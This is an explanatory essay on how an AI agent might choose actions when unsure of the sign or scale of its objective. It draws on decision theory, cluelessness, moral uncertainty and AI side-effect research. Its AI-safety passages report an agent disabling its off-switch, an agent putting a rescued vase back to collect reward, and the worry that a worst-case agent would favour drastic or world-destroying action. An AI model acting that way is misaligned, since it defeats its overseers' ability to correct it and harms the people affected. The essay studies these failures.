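In one version of Ortoleva's own model, the agent has two sets of distributions, one inside the other. It leaves a status quo only if every distribution in the larger set favors the move. When there is no status quo, it applies the worst-case rule to the smaller set. Suppose the larger set runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and the smaller from 0.6 to 0.7. Without a status quo, the agent raises the level fully, because the worst expected score from doing so is 2. If it regards J = 0 as the status quo, it stays there,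 even though it has learned nothing new about the owner.

Inertia can even keep the agent from asking the owner. When the level is already fully raised, asking scores 9 under either sign, but staying put scores 10 if R is true. If the agent's credences in R run as high as 0.97, staying put has an expected score of 9.4 at the top of the range. Asking is therefore not better across the whole range, so the agent stays put. The same agent would ask immediately if the status quo were J = 0.

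The problem gets worse if the agent has no credences about the owner at all. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecision about beliefs, which Bewley's theory describes, from indecision about tastes, in which the agent has one probability distribution but several utility functions. The reservoir agent's doubt is closer to indecision about tastes. If its utility functions are R and −R, no gate setting can be better than another under both.

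Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, describe an agent more conservative than Bewley's. It leaves the status quo only if the worst expected score of the new policy exceeds the best expected score of the old one. Suppose p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and the status quo is J = 5, with an expected score between 1 and 4. Raising the level fully has an expected score between 2 and 8. The change has the higher expected score at every p in that range, so Bewley's agent makes it. The twofold agent keeps the status quo because the change's worst expected score, 2, is below the status quo's best, 4. Echenique and colleagues have in mind people who know the range of results an option can have but cannot compare two options one scenario at a time.

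Inertia does protect the agent from one kind of exploitation. Suppose an agent owns option a and someone offers it b, which it cannot rank against a. If it accepts, it may then be offered a⁻, which is slightly worse than a but also unranked against b. An agent that swaps freely between unranked options can end up with a⁻ when it could have kept a. Bewley's agent avoids this loss by refusing the first swap.

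It can also refuse a sure gain that comes in two parts. Suppose p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and someone offers the agent a bonus of 1, whatever the owner wants, for raising the level by 5. The expected gain is between −1 and 4, so the agent declines. It then declines the same bonus for lowering the level by 5, where the expected gain is between −2 and 3. Accepting both offers would have returned the water to its original level and earned 2 for certain.

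### Where zero lies

A worst-case agent does not favor the status quo for its own sake. It aims for J = 0 at the reservoir because both objectives give the same score there, which depends on where each objective's zero is set. An unavoidable loss of 5 under −R moves its choice to J = −2.5, as the bonus of 5 under R did. The agent lowers the water to compensate for a loss it did not cause and cannot undo, even if the low-water owner doesn't exist. If the unavoidable loss were 20, the best policy would be J = −10, and the agent would lower the water as far as it could, with no evidence that anyone wanted this.

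More generally, adding a constant a to every score under R and b to every score under −R moves the worst-case choice to (b − a)/2, or to the nearest limit of the gate. Such constants make no difference under a single known objective, but they can change which policy has the best worst case across two. They don't affect the expected-value rule, minimax regret or Bewley's rule, which compare policies only by the differences between their scores under the same objective. The choice under Bewley's rule does, however, depend on which policy counts as the status quo.

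Changing the zero point can also make inaction the wrong choice for a worst-case agent, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the engineers score the water level from the bottom of the reservoir instead of from its present level. If leaving the gate alone scores 3 under R and −3 under −R, only an empty reservoir scores 0 under both. The worst-case agent drains the reservoir because its worst possible score is then 0 instead of −3.

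### Drastic action as a precaution

The same reasoning leads to a more alarming conclusion if the "reservoir" is the whole world. Physicists have considered the possibility of vacuum decay: if empty space is not in its most stable state, a region of more stable space could form and expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its way. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that a worst-case agent would regard vacuum decay as the best possible event, because it would remove any chance of humanity being tortured for eternity. The objection was to the worst-case rule under the name "MMEU rule". *Knightian uncertainty*, a post that rejects the rule, uses that name for maximising minimum expected utility.

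An agent that judges actions by their worst expected score may take drastic action rather than do nothing. Suppose a dam may burst if the agent leaves its gate alone, and a burst scores −100 whatever the owner wanted. The agent knows only that the probability of a burst is between 0 and 0.1. Demolishing the dam in a controlled way scores −8 for certain. Leaving the dam alone has a worst expected score of −10, so the worst-case agent demolishes it. An expected-value agent that puts the probability at 0.05 gets an expected score of −5 for leaving the dam alone, so it leaves it alone.

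An expected-value agent would also demolish the dam if it put the probability of a burst above 0.08, or above 0.008 if a burst scored −1,000. But it needs a reason to think a burst is that likely, whereas a worst-case agent acts if it merely cannot rule out that probability.

The objection assumes that the drastic action is certain to work and that its worst result is bearable. If demolishing the dam could also go wrong and flood the valley, its worst case might be as bad as that of leaving the dam alone. Vacuum decay looks attractive to a worst-case agent only because the agent is sure that nothing would exist afterwards and assigns that outcome a value of zero. An agent that doubted the effects of unfamiliar actions would not be sure of this. The objection is therefore strongest against an agent that imagines many disasters and is too confident in its remedies.

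### Why precaution can forbid every option

Inaction may also be harmful in ordinary ways. Lawmakers and campaigners have applied the precautionary principle to risks such as chemicals and new crops. Strong versions of it forbid any action that might do serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option. Banning a pesticide may lead to more malaria, and refusing to build nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal. Slow approval of a drug protects some patients from side effects and leaves others untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others, in part because they mind losing what they have more than missing out on gains.

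If raising the reservoir's level, lowering it and leaving it where it is could each do serious harm under one sign of the objective, the principle can apply to all three. It recommends leaving the gate alone only if harm from doing nothing does not count.

Defenders of precaution have answered with narrower principles. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits the worst-case rule to cases where the philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable. In these cases, the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes some of the far-fetched disasters a worst-case agent might consider.

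These conditions fit choices such as whether to risk a catastrophe for a little extra growth. They fit the sign-flip case badly, because each possible loss comes with an equally large possible gain, and an owner who would hate to lose 10 has no obvious reason to be indifferent to gaining 10.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers Sunstein more directly. Steel requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle must not rule out the precaution it recommends. He also prefers less costly precautions to more costly ones that achieve the same end. Consistency rules out using the principle to justify leaving the gate alone if the same evidence of harm would equally justify moving it. Asking the owner passes the test, since it scores 9 under both signs. When the agent cannot ask, Steel's requirement still rules out an inconsistent recommendation but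 does not identify a better one.

### Acts whose long-run effects have no known sign

Moral philosophers face a version of the same problem, because the distant effects of an act may matter more than the immediate ones and could be good or bad. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, then delays others they meet, and sooner or later changes which children are conceived. Everything those children and their descendants do is partly an effect of the original act.

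Greaves argues that these effects neither fade nor cancel out. If an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. The total is therefore likely to be much larger than the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can say whether it is positive.

Greaves nevertheless thinks that this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping leads to one. It is reasonable to give both the same probability, so they cancel in the expected value, although the actual effects almost certainly won't cancel. This is the case where the agent has a credence of exactly one half in each sign of a component. Not helping has just as many unknown effects as helping, so inaction is no safer.

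"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves discusses donations for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population, and people have serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not mirror images of each other, so symmetry gives no reason to set p at one half. (A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), contends that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

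Greaves suggests describing such a person's state of mind by a set of credences, and considers three tests of which acts are permissible. At a reservoir whose agent cannot ask the owner, with p between 0.3 and 0.8, they give very different verdicts:

- The liberal test permits an act unless some other act is better at every credence. It permits every gate setting.
- The restrictive test permits an act only if no other act is better at any credence. It permits nothing.
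- The supervaluational test treats permissibility as indeterminate when the credences disagree. An act is definitely wrong if, at each credence, some alternative is better.

Greaves finds the last of these the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but it gives surprisingly little support to doing nothing. Raising the level is best at every credence above 0.5 and lowering it is best at every credence below 0.5, so leaving the gate alone avoids being definitely wrong only because it ties with the other two options at exactly 0.5. If the agent's set contained only the reports of two experts, 0.3 and 0.8, leaving the gate alone would be the only one of the three pure options that was definitely wrong.

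Many people respond to complex cluelessness as Bewley's theory would predict. Greaves notes that some people drawn to effective altruism, the project of doing as much good as possible with given resources, delay donating until they are more confident that it will help. But keeping the money leaves some children to die, which also affects the population, and the long-run value of that effect is just as unclear. Greaves adds that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. The discomfort about donations may therefore have some other source.

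### Leaving out the unclear part

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that many of effective altruists' priority rankings are in tension with reasonable assumptions about choice under deep uncertainty. The argument relies on the maximality rule, which is the same as Greaves's liberal test. In Mogensen's main example, a donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, or to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put illustrative numbers on it:

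| Donation | Child saved from malaria | Child granted a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after a donation for bednets. The expected total is then 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60 and 15 for bednets. Maximality permits either donation. A donor who judges by the worst case chooses Make-A-Wish, and a donor who follows Bewley's rule keeps giving to whichever charity they gave to first.

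The example also shows that a small change in the edge of a credence set can change which choices are permissible. If the probability of running out of resources after a bednet donation is q, the expected total is 60 − 150q, which equals 6 when q is 0.36. A donor whose range for q stops at 0.35 must give to the bednet charity, while one whose range stops at 0.37 may give to either. A participant in the discussion of *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes the related complaint that, if the foundations are vague, a rule is more plausible when its output changes continuously with them.

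Kollin and colleagues want to recover the common intuition that the donor should choose bednets. They propose "bracketing", in which the donor sets aside the effects whose overall direction is unclear and decides based on the rest. In the simpler, bottom-up form, the donor leaves out every beneficiary for whom it is indeterminate which option is better. This removes future beneficiaries and leaves a comparison of 10 with 1.

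In the reservoir example, bracketing ignores the side effect that the worst-case rule penalizes. The agent knows that the owner wants electricity but not whether the owner wants the water high or low. Let p again lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Running the turbines fully has an expected score between 1.2 and 9.2, and running them gently has one between 3.4 and 4.4, so the better option depends on p. If we treat electricity and water level as separate beneficiaries, an agent that uses bracketing ignores the water level and runs the turbines fully. An agent that follows the worst-case rule runs them gently. When the objective is just R or −R, bracketing leaves the agent no basis for a decision.

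Bottom-up bracketing also has a serious flaw, which Kollin and colleagues illustrate with three beneficiaries and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If the event happens, option a gives the beneficiaries 1, 10 and 0, and option b gives them 0, 0 and 20. If it does not happen, the amounts for the second and third beneficiaries are swapped. Option b totals 20 either way, and option a totals 11. But it is unclear which option is better for the second beneficiary or for the third, so under bottom-up bracketing only the first counts, and the agent chooses a.

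Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down form, which judges options by the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. In this example that group is all three beneficiaries, so the top-down form favours b. The forum post *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the simpler form as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

Both forms can produce cycles, in which a ranks above b, b above c and c above a, because different comparisons leave out different beneficiaries. A critic can try to exploit this with a series of trades that leaves the agent with a worse version of what it started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that the agent should first rule out any plan that is clearly worse, counting everyone, than another available plan, and then apply bracketing to the rest. They admit that this may fail to recommend gathering information even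 when that seems obviously right.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has a more basic objection to a principle that bottom-up bracketing satisfies. He argues that when it is unclear which option is better for someone, the reasons concerning that person have not cancelled out exactly, so a small reason elsewhere need not decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues answer that this begs the question, since bracketing is the proposal that such a person provides no reason either way. But their reply does little to reassure someone who thinks the future matters enormously and is merely hard to predict, because leaving the reservoir's water level out of the decision does not stop the water from falling.

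### Penalising change relative to inaction

AI designers face the problem in a practical form when they want a machine to do a task without damaging things nobody thought to mention. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), give the agent a set of auxiliary goals as well as its main reward. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could attain if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the adjusted reward is

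$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z(s)} \sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|.$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(s) scales it relative to the scores attainable by doing nothing. The penalty applies to any change in the agent's abilities, whether they increase or decrease.

The absolute value in attainable utility preservation (AUP) has the same effect as the one in the worst-case rule. An agent that did not know whether each change in its abilities was good or bad, and assumed the worst about all of them, would subtract exactly the same sum of absolute changes. Unlike the worst-case rule, AUP protects the agent's abilities rather than the present state. Suppose draining the reservoir lowers the best attainable score for high water from 10 to 4, because the rain takes a year to refill it, and leaves the best attainable score for low water at 10. The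 penalty is then 6. If the agent can release water as quickly as it likes, raising the level changes neither attainable score, so there is no penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent had to reach its goal without pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing a rescue or interfering with somebody's food on a conveyor belt. AUP succeeded in all five worlds, although the auxiliary goals contained no information about what the designers cared about. A version that penalised only decreases in ability disabled the off-switch, because staying switched on increases what an agent can achieve and this version did not penalise increases. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a single random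 auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

These results depend on what counts as doing nothing. If the agent instead compared the world with its starting state, it would have a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. At the reservoir, it would try to stop the water from rising in spring. In the conveyor-belt world, the version of AUP that used this baseline interfered with the food.

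Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The AUP version with this baseline also failed the rescue test.

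Krakovna and colleagues proposed the stepwise baseline used in standard AUP, which compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment. It removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but also its reason to clean up after itself. Suppose the reservoir agent opens the gate to flush out sediment. The penalty for opening it is small, because the agent could still close it. One step later, "doing nothing" means leaving the gate open, so the agent pays no penalty as the water drains away. Krakovna has since pointed out that some offsetting is desirable, such as when an agent has opened a door and closes it before the wind blows in and breaks something.

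No choice of baseline solves the problem when inaction is dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a bend leaves the road, and a penalty for deviating from that outcome discourages steering.

### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can avoid this difficulty if its default is to act as a competent person would instead of doing nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that applies the worst-case rule to models of the world and can hand over any decision to a mentor. It starts with a large class of models and updates their probabilities as it observes more. At each step it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability passes a threshold β, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case score across those models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it considers more models.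 The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than the agent's own pessimistic estimate.

The main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. For a given event and a given small probability δ, if β is high enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never causes the event for the first time. The mentor may cause it, after which it counts as precedented. The designers don't need to list the events they fear, but they do need to make the agent pessimistic enough to cover those events. Events that take more computation to recognise require more pessimism.

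The proof relies on a broad class of models. For any model that fits the agent's experience, the class also contains one that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts the lowest possible reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two models apart by observation until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent continues to take the second model into account and avoids the event.

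This partly answers the vacuum-decay objection. Destroying the world to prevent something worse would be unprecedented, so one of the agent's models would predict the lowest possible reward afterwards. The same reasoning applies to doing nothing, because Cohen and Hutter define an event by the agent's history together with its next action, which may be to do nothing. If the agent has never left the gate shut during a flood, leaving it shut also counts as unprecedented.

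A further theorem shows that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. Both results assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the performance result also assumes that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers. The agent would need far more computing power than any real machine has.

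The safety theorem holds whatever the reward measures, so an agent trained on −R instead of R would still avoid unprecedented events. But the performance theorem would guarantee only that the agent does at least as well as the mentor *according to −R*, which does not help an owner who wants R. If the mentor once emptied the reservoir for repairs, emptying it is no longer unprecedented, and neither theorem prevents the agent from doing so every year.

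## Putting rival objectives on one scale

The reservoir scores assume that an owner who wants low water cares about it exactly as much as an owner who wants high water. This need not be true. One might want a slightly better view, and the other might want to keep a house dry. Let the second candidate objective be −kR, where k is a positive number that measures how much the level matters if the sign is reversed. A policy that scores J under R then has an expected score of

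$$pJ - (1-p)kJ = \bigl[p - k(1-p)\bigr]J,$$

so an expected-value agent raises the level only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 for k = 0.5, 1/2 for k = 1 and 2/3 for k = 2. An agent with p = 0.6 raises the level fully if k is 1 and lowers it fully if k is 2.

An agent with even odds on the sign therefore can't work out what to do until it knows k. Its credence of one half may be based on excellent records of how often owners want high water, but those records needn't show how much the owners want it. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine k either, because it puts weights on objectives whose units are arbitrary.

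### What choices reveal

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world is true. They usually approach it as observers inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices. If the reservoir agent is indifferent between all gate settings, its credence could be 1/2 with k = 1 or 2/3 with k = 2, and its choices would be the same. The economist Drèze shows that this result is general. Choices among bets cannot separate probabilities from utility scales, because the two enter expected utility only as products.

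Drèze's example is a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. A decision theorist studies how the sailor would bet money on a safe crossing, minor damage or a lost mast, but cannot tell how likely the sailor thinks each outcome is. The theorist can learn more if the probabilities change. For example, taking on a crew would make losing the mast less likely, and tomorrow's forecast would change the odds of a storm.

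The reservoir agent cannot change what the owner wants, but it can receive information. Suppose it expects one of two equally likely reports, which would move p to 0.8 or 0.4. A gain worth g if R is true and h if R is false would be worth 0.8g + 0.2h after the first report and 0.4g + 0.6h after the second. If the agent values the gain equally after either report, g must equal h, and the observer has found a unit that the two objectives share. Drèze concedes that this method's full conditions will rarely hold.

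*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses hypothetical odds instead. An observer could ask the reservoir agent what it would do if the probability of R were 2/3. If it would then be indifferent, k is 2, and its actual choices reveal p. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this method relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique answer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

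These methods can at best recover a k that the agent already uses, so they don't help an agent that is trying to decide what k should be.

### Which rules need a common scale

Adding a constant to all of an objective's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change the objective's ranking of policies, but it can change the result of a rule that combines objectives. The last two columns of the table give the choice of J when the agent cannot ask the owner.

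| Rule | Does an added constant matter? | Does the scale matter? | Choice at k = 1 | Choice at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.6 | No | Yes | 10 | −10 |
| Minimax regret over R and −kR | No | Yes | 0 | −3.3 |
| Smooth rule, p = 0.6, c = 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Worst case over R and −kR | Yes | In general, but not here | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, p from 0.6 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 0 |
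| Unanimity over R and −kR | No | No | No ranking | No ranking |
| Unanimity, p from 0.6 to 0.9 | No | Yes | 10 | No ranking |

A regret-minimising agent compares a regret of 10 − J under R with one of k(10 + J) under −kR. The two regrets are equal at J = 10(1 − k)/(1 + k), so the agent favours the objective with the larger scale.

The worst-case agent's choice does not depend on k only because both objectives equal zero at the same gate setting. If every policy scored 5 more under R, the agent would choose J = −5/(1 + k), which depends on k.

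The unanimity rule over objectives needs neither a common zero nor a common unit, so an agent that distrusts every proposed value of k can still conclude that asking the owner is better than leaving the gate alone. The agent loses this advantage if it applies the rule to a range of credences, because the result then depends on k. Credences from 0.6 to 0.9 all lead to the same choice if k is 1, but not if k is 2, because the threshold is then 2/3, which falls inside the range.

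### Giving objectives an equal say

People who are unsure which moral theory is true face the same problem. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory's reasons favour an option. This is the expected-value rule with moral theories as the candidate objectives, so it needs a unit common to all the theories. When there is no such unit, MacAskill and colleagues look for a way to give theories with equal credence equal influence.

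The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same range, by treating the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give them the same variance, by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation. They argue that Lockhart's method gives too much influence to theories that put almost every option at one extreme or the other. For example, someone might have 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If the ranges are equal, telling one lie is as bad as that outcome, so this person must not lie to a murderer even to save their family.

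Normalizing R and −kR by range or by standard deviation gives the same relative weights. Both measures are k times as large for −kR as for R, so dividing by either one has the same effect as setting k = 1. Critics of variance normalization object that splitting one option into two can change how much influence each theory has. Splitting an option doesn't change the relative influence of R and −kR, because their standard deviations change in the same proportion.

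Some other methods do not treat an objective and its opposite equally. Suppose the gate has three settings, with J at 10, 0 and −20, and the agent equalises the distance from the average score to the best score. That distance is 13.3 under R and 16.7 under −R, so the agent shrinks −R by a fifth and raises the water level whenever its credence in R is above 0.44. It favours high water only because the water can fall further than it can rise. MacAskill and colleagues consider it an advantage of normalising by variance that a theory and its inverse get differences of equal size and opposite sign.

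### Is equal scale a discovery?

MacAskill and colleagues offer variance normalisation as a way to decide when there is no fact about how the theories compare, and argue that it gives wrong answers when there is one. In one of their examples, Meursault gradually stops believing that art, other people and finally his own happiness have value. If his successive views must all have the same variance, the things he still values count for more after each loss, until he believes in nothing and their value suddenly drops to zero.

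Normalisation can mislead the reservoir agent in the same way. Suppose an owner who wants low water barely cares about the level, so that k is 0.01. An agent with p = 0.4 should raise the level, because p is well above the threshold of about 0.01. After normalising, the agent lowers the level fully instead.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that one theory can be an "amplified" version of another, with the same ranking of options but higher stakes. Someone who used to value their family above strangers may decide that everyone matters equally, either because family matters less than they had believed or because strangers matter more. Both views rank options identically, but the stakes are higher in the second. If this is right, −R, −2R and −0.5R are different objectives, and the agent needs a credence in each.

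An agent that is uncertain about k can reach different decisions depending on which objective's scale it fixes before averaging. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. If it fixes the scale of R at 1, the average scale of −R is 1.25, and it raises the level only if p exceeds 0.56. If it instead fixes the scale of −R at 1, the scale of R is 1/k, which is also equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, so it raises the level if p exceeds 0.44. At even odds on the sign, the agent chooses low water in the first case and high water in the second.

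MacAskill and colleagues can avoid this conflict because they think choiceworthiness comes in absolute amounts, as mass does. The agent could then measure both objectives against a third scale. But it would need credences about the absolute size of each objective, and MacAskill and colleagues can offer only the usual methods of ethics for forming them, which are intuitions about cases and theoretical argument.

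Another approach is to find something that matters equally under both objectives. Suppose any owner of the reservoir wants electricity. If an owner who wants high water would give up 1 unit of electricity for a given rise, and one who wants low water would give up 2 units for an equal fall, then k is 2. This assumes that electricity is worth the same to both owners. The choice of what to treat as equally valuable can also change the answer. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so we might treat saving one person as equally valuable under both. Suppose the utilitarian values a life at its length in years, and the prioritarian values it at the square root of that length. If the person is 16 and would gain nine years, one prioritarian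 unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If the person is 64, it equals about 17.

In the sign-flip case, if the agent suspects a stray minus sign in otherwise correct code, k is 1 because negating a number does not change its size. If the agent is instead unsure what the owner wanted the water for, equal stakes (k = 1) are only an assumption. That assumption may be reasonable when the agent knows nothing about the stakes, but any evidence about them should override it.

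### Bargaining between objectives

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, avoid a common scale by treating theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. At the reservoir, the agent chooses the J that maximises

$$(J - d_1)^{p}\,(-kJ - d_2)^{1-p},$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the scores of a "disagreement point", the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Rescaling an objective multiplies this product by the same factor for every policy, and an added constant cancels out, so neither affects the choice.

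The choice depends on the disagreement point. If each party gets its worst available score when they disagree, here −10 and −10k, the solution is J = 10(2p − 1) for any k. This equals the average result of raising the level with probability p and otherwise lowering it, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the same holds for any two opposed options. At p = 0.6 the agent chooses J = 2, and its choice does not jump at p = 0.5. If it can ask the owner, it does so whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95, exactly as an expected-value agent with k = 1 would.

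If the disagreement point is doing nothing, any change that improves one of the two opposed objectives worsens the other, so the agent keeps the current gate setting, as Bewley's agent does. Bargaining removes the need for k, but the agent must now justify its disagreement point.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further problems. The bargaining agent considers a moderate gate setting no better than a weighted coin toss between the extremes if the setting and the toss have the same average score. But people who want to split a donation between two causes would usually be less happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. The solution also depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Suppose two equally likely theories disagree about two choices, and the first choice matters much more under one theory while the second matters much more under the other. The agent tosses a fair coin for each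 choice if it makes them separately, but if it makes them together, it can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. This is much better under both theories.

The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published paper leaves open how bargaining compares with a version that normalises the theories.

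### When everyone wants more money

Operations researchers often plan for someone whose preferences they only partly know. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) describes preference-robust optimisation, which applies the worst-case rule to a set of possible utility functions. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* limits the set with conditions such as risk aversion and known preferences between particular lotteries.

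This work avoids the sign problem by assuming the sign is known. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) considers only utility functions that never decrease as the reward rises, and sets each to 0 at the lowest reward and 1 at the highest. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) calls both conditions common in decision theory. If a function meets both conditions, its negative does not. The first condition fixes the sign, and the second gives every function the same range, as Lockhart's method does.

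The assumption about the sign is harmless when the reward is money, because nearly everyone prefers more of it. The assumption about scale can affect the decision. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* notes that normalising utility functions can change which one gives the lowest score, even though each still represents the same preferences.

Suppose a planner must choose for a client between $30 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100. The planner does not know whether the client's utility is proportional to the amount or to its square root. With both functions scaled from 0 to 1, the $30 scores 0.30 under the first and 0.55 under the second, and the coin toss scores 0.50 under both. A planner who follows the worst-case rule therefore chooses the coin toss. If the planner halves the second function, its scores fall to 0.27 for the $30 and 0.25 for the coin toss. These are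 now the lowest scores for each option, so the planner chooses the $30, even though each function still ranks the options as it did before.

*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that worst-case decisions can be too conservative when the set of possible utility functions is large, and proposes a way to shrink it. This helps because the remaining functions all still rank more money above less. R and −R rank water levels in opposite orders, so the agent can shrink the set containing them only by ruling out one of the signs.

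Money could still help the reservoir agent estimate k. Suppose one owner would pay $10,000 to have the level raised fully, and another would pay $20,000 to have it lowered fully. Then k is 2, provided a dollar is worth the same to both.

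## Learning the sign and acting over time

An agent that cannot deduce the sign of its objective from what it already knows may still be able to learn it. In the reservoir example so far, the owner has always answered correctly and in time, and the agent has always obeyed. If the owner can be wrong, an expected-value agent often still gains by asking, but a worst-case agent may give something up to get an answer and then ignore it.

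### What an answer is worth

If getting a reliable answer lowers its score by 1, an expected-value agent asks whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95. It scores 9 if it asks, and its expected score if it acts without an answer is 10 × |2p − 1|, which is less than 9 in that range.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in general that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers an agent's expected score. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains the proof with a table that has a row for each act and a column for each thing the agent might learn. The table below does this for p = 0.6 and an owner whose answer is right 70% of the time, leaving out the fee.

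| | Answer "high" (probability 0.54) | Answer "low" (probability 0.46) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | +5.6 | −2.2 | +2 |
| Lower | −5.6 | +2.2 | −2 |
| Better of the two | +5.6 | +2.2 | +4 |

An agent that doesn't ask has to pick one row and accept its average. An agent that asks can take the better entry in each column, and the average of the largest entries is never below the largest average:

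$$\mathbb{E}_e\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

Here a is an act, U(a) its score and e the evidence. The answer is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the agent would give up 1 for it. At p = 0.8 the agent would raise the level after either answer, so the answer is worthless. The agent would give up 1 for an answer with 70% accuracy only if p lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

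Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule, and that learning leaves the value of every outcome unchanged. Bradley and Steele point out that the last assumption fails when a friend tells you how a novel ends. The guarantee also holds only on average. If the owner wants high water and gives the wrong answer, the agent lowers the level and scores −10 instead of the +10 it would have scored without asking.

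### Waiting before an irreversible act

Sometimes an agent will learn the sign of its objective without having to investigate, and it must decide whether to act before then. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more gives even a risk-neutral planner a reason to delay irreversible development, because a planner who waits can still choose either way and may choose better with later information.

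Suppose the owner will return in a month and reliably say, at no charge, which level they want. Waiting a month uses up a fifth of the season, so the agent can then score at most 8. With p at 0.6, raising the level now has an expected score of 2. An agent that forgot about the owner's return would value waiting at only 1.6, since it would expect to raise the level anyway, a month later. But if it waits for the answer, it scores 8 under either sign. Economists call the difference between 8 and 1.6, which is 6.4, the quasi-option value of waiting.

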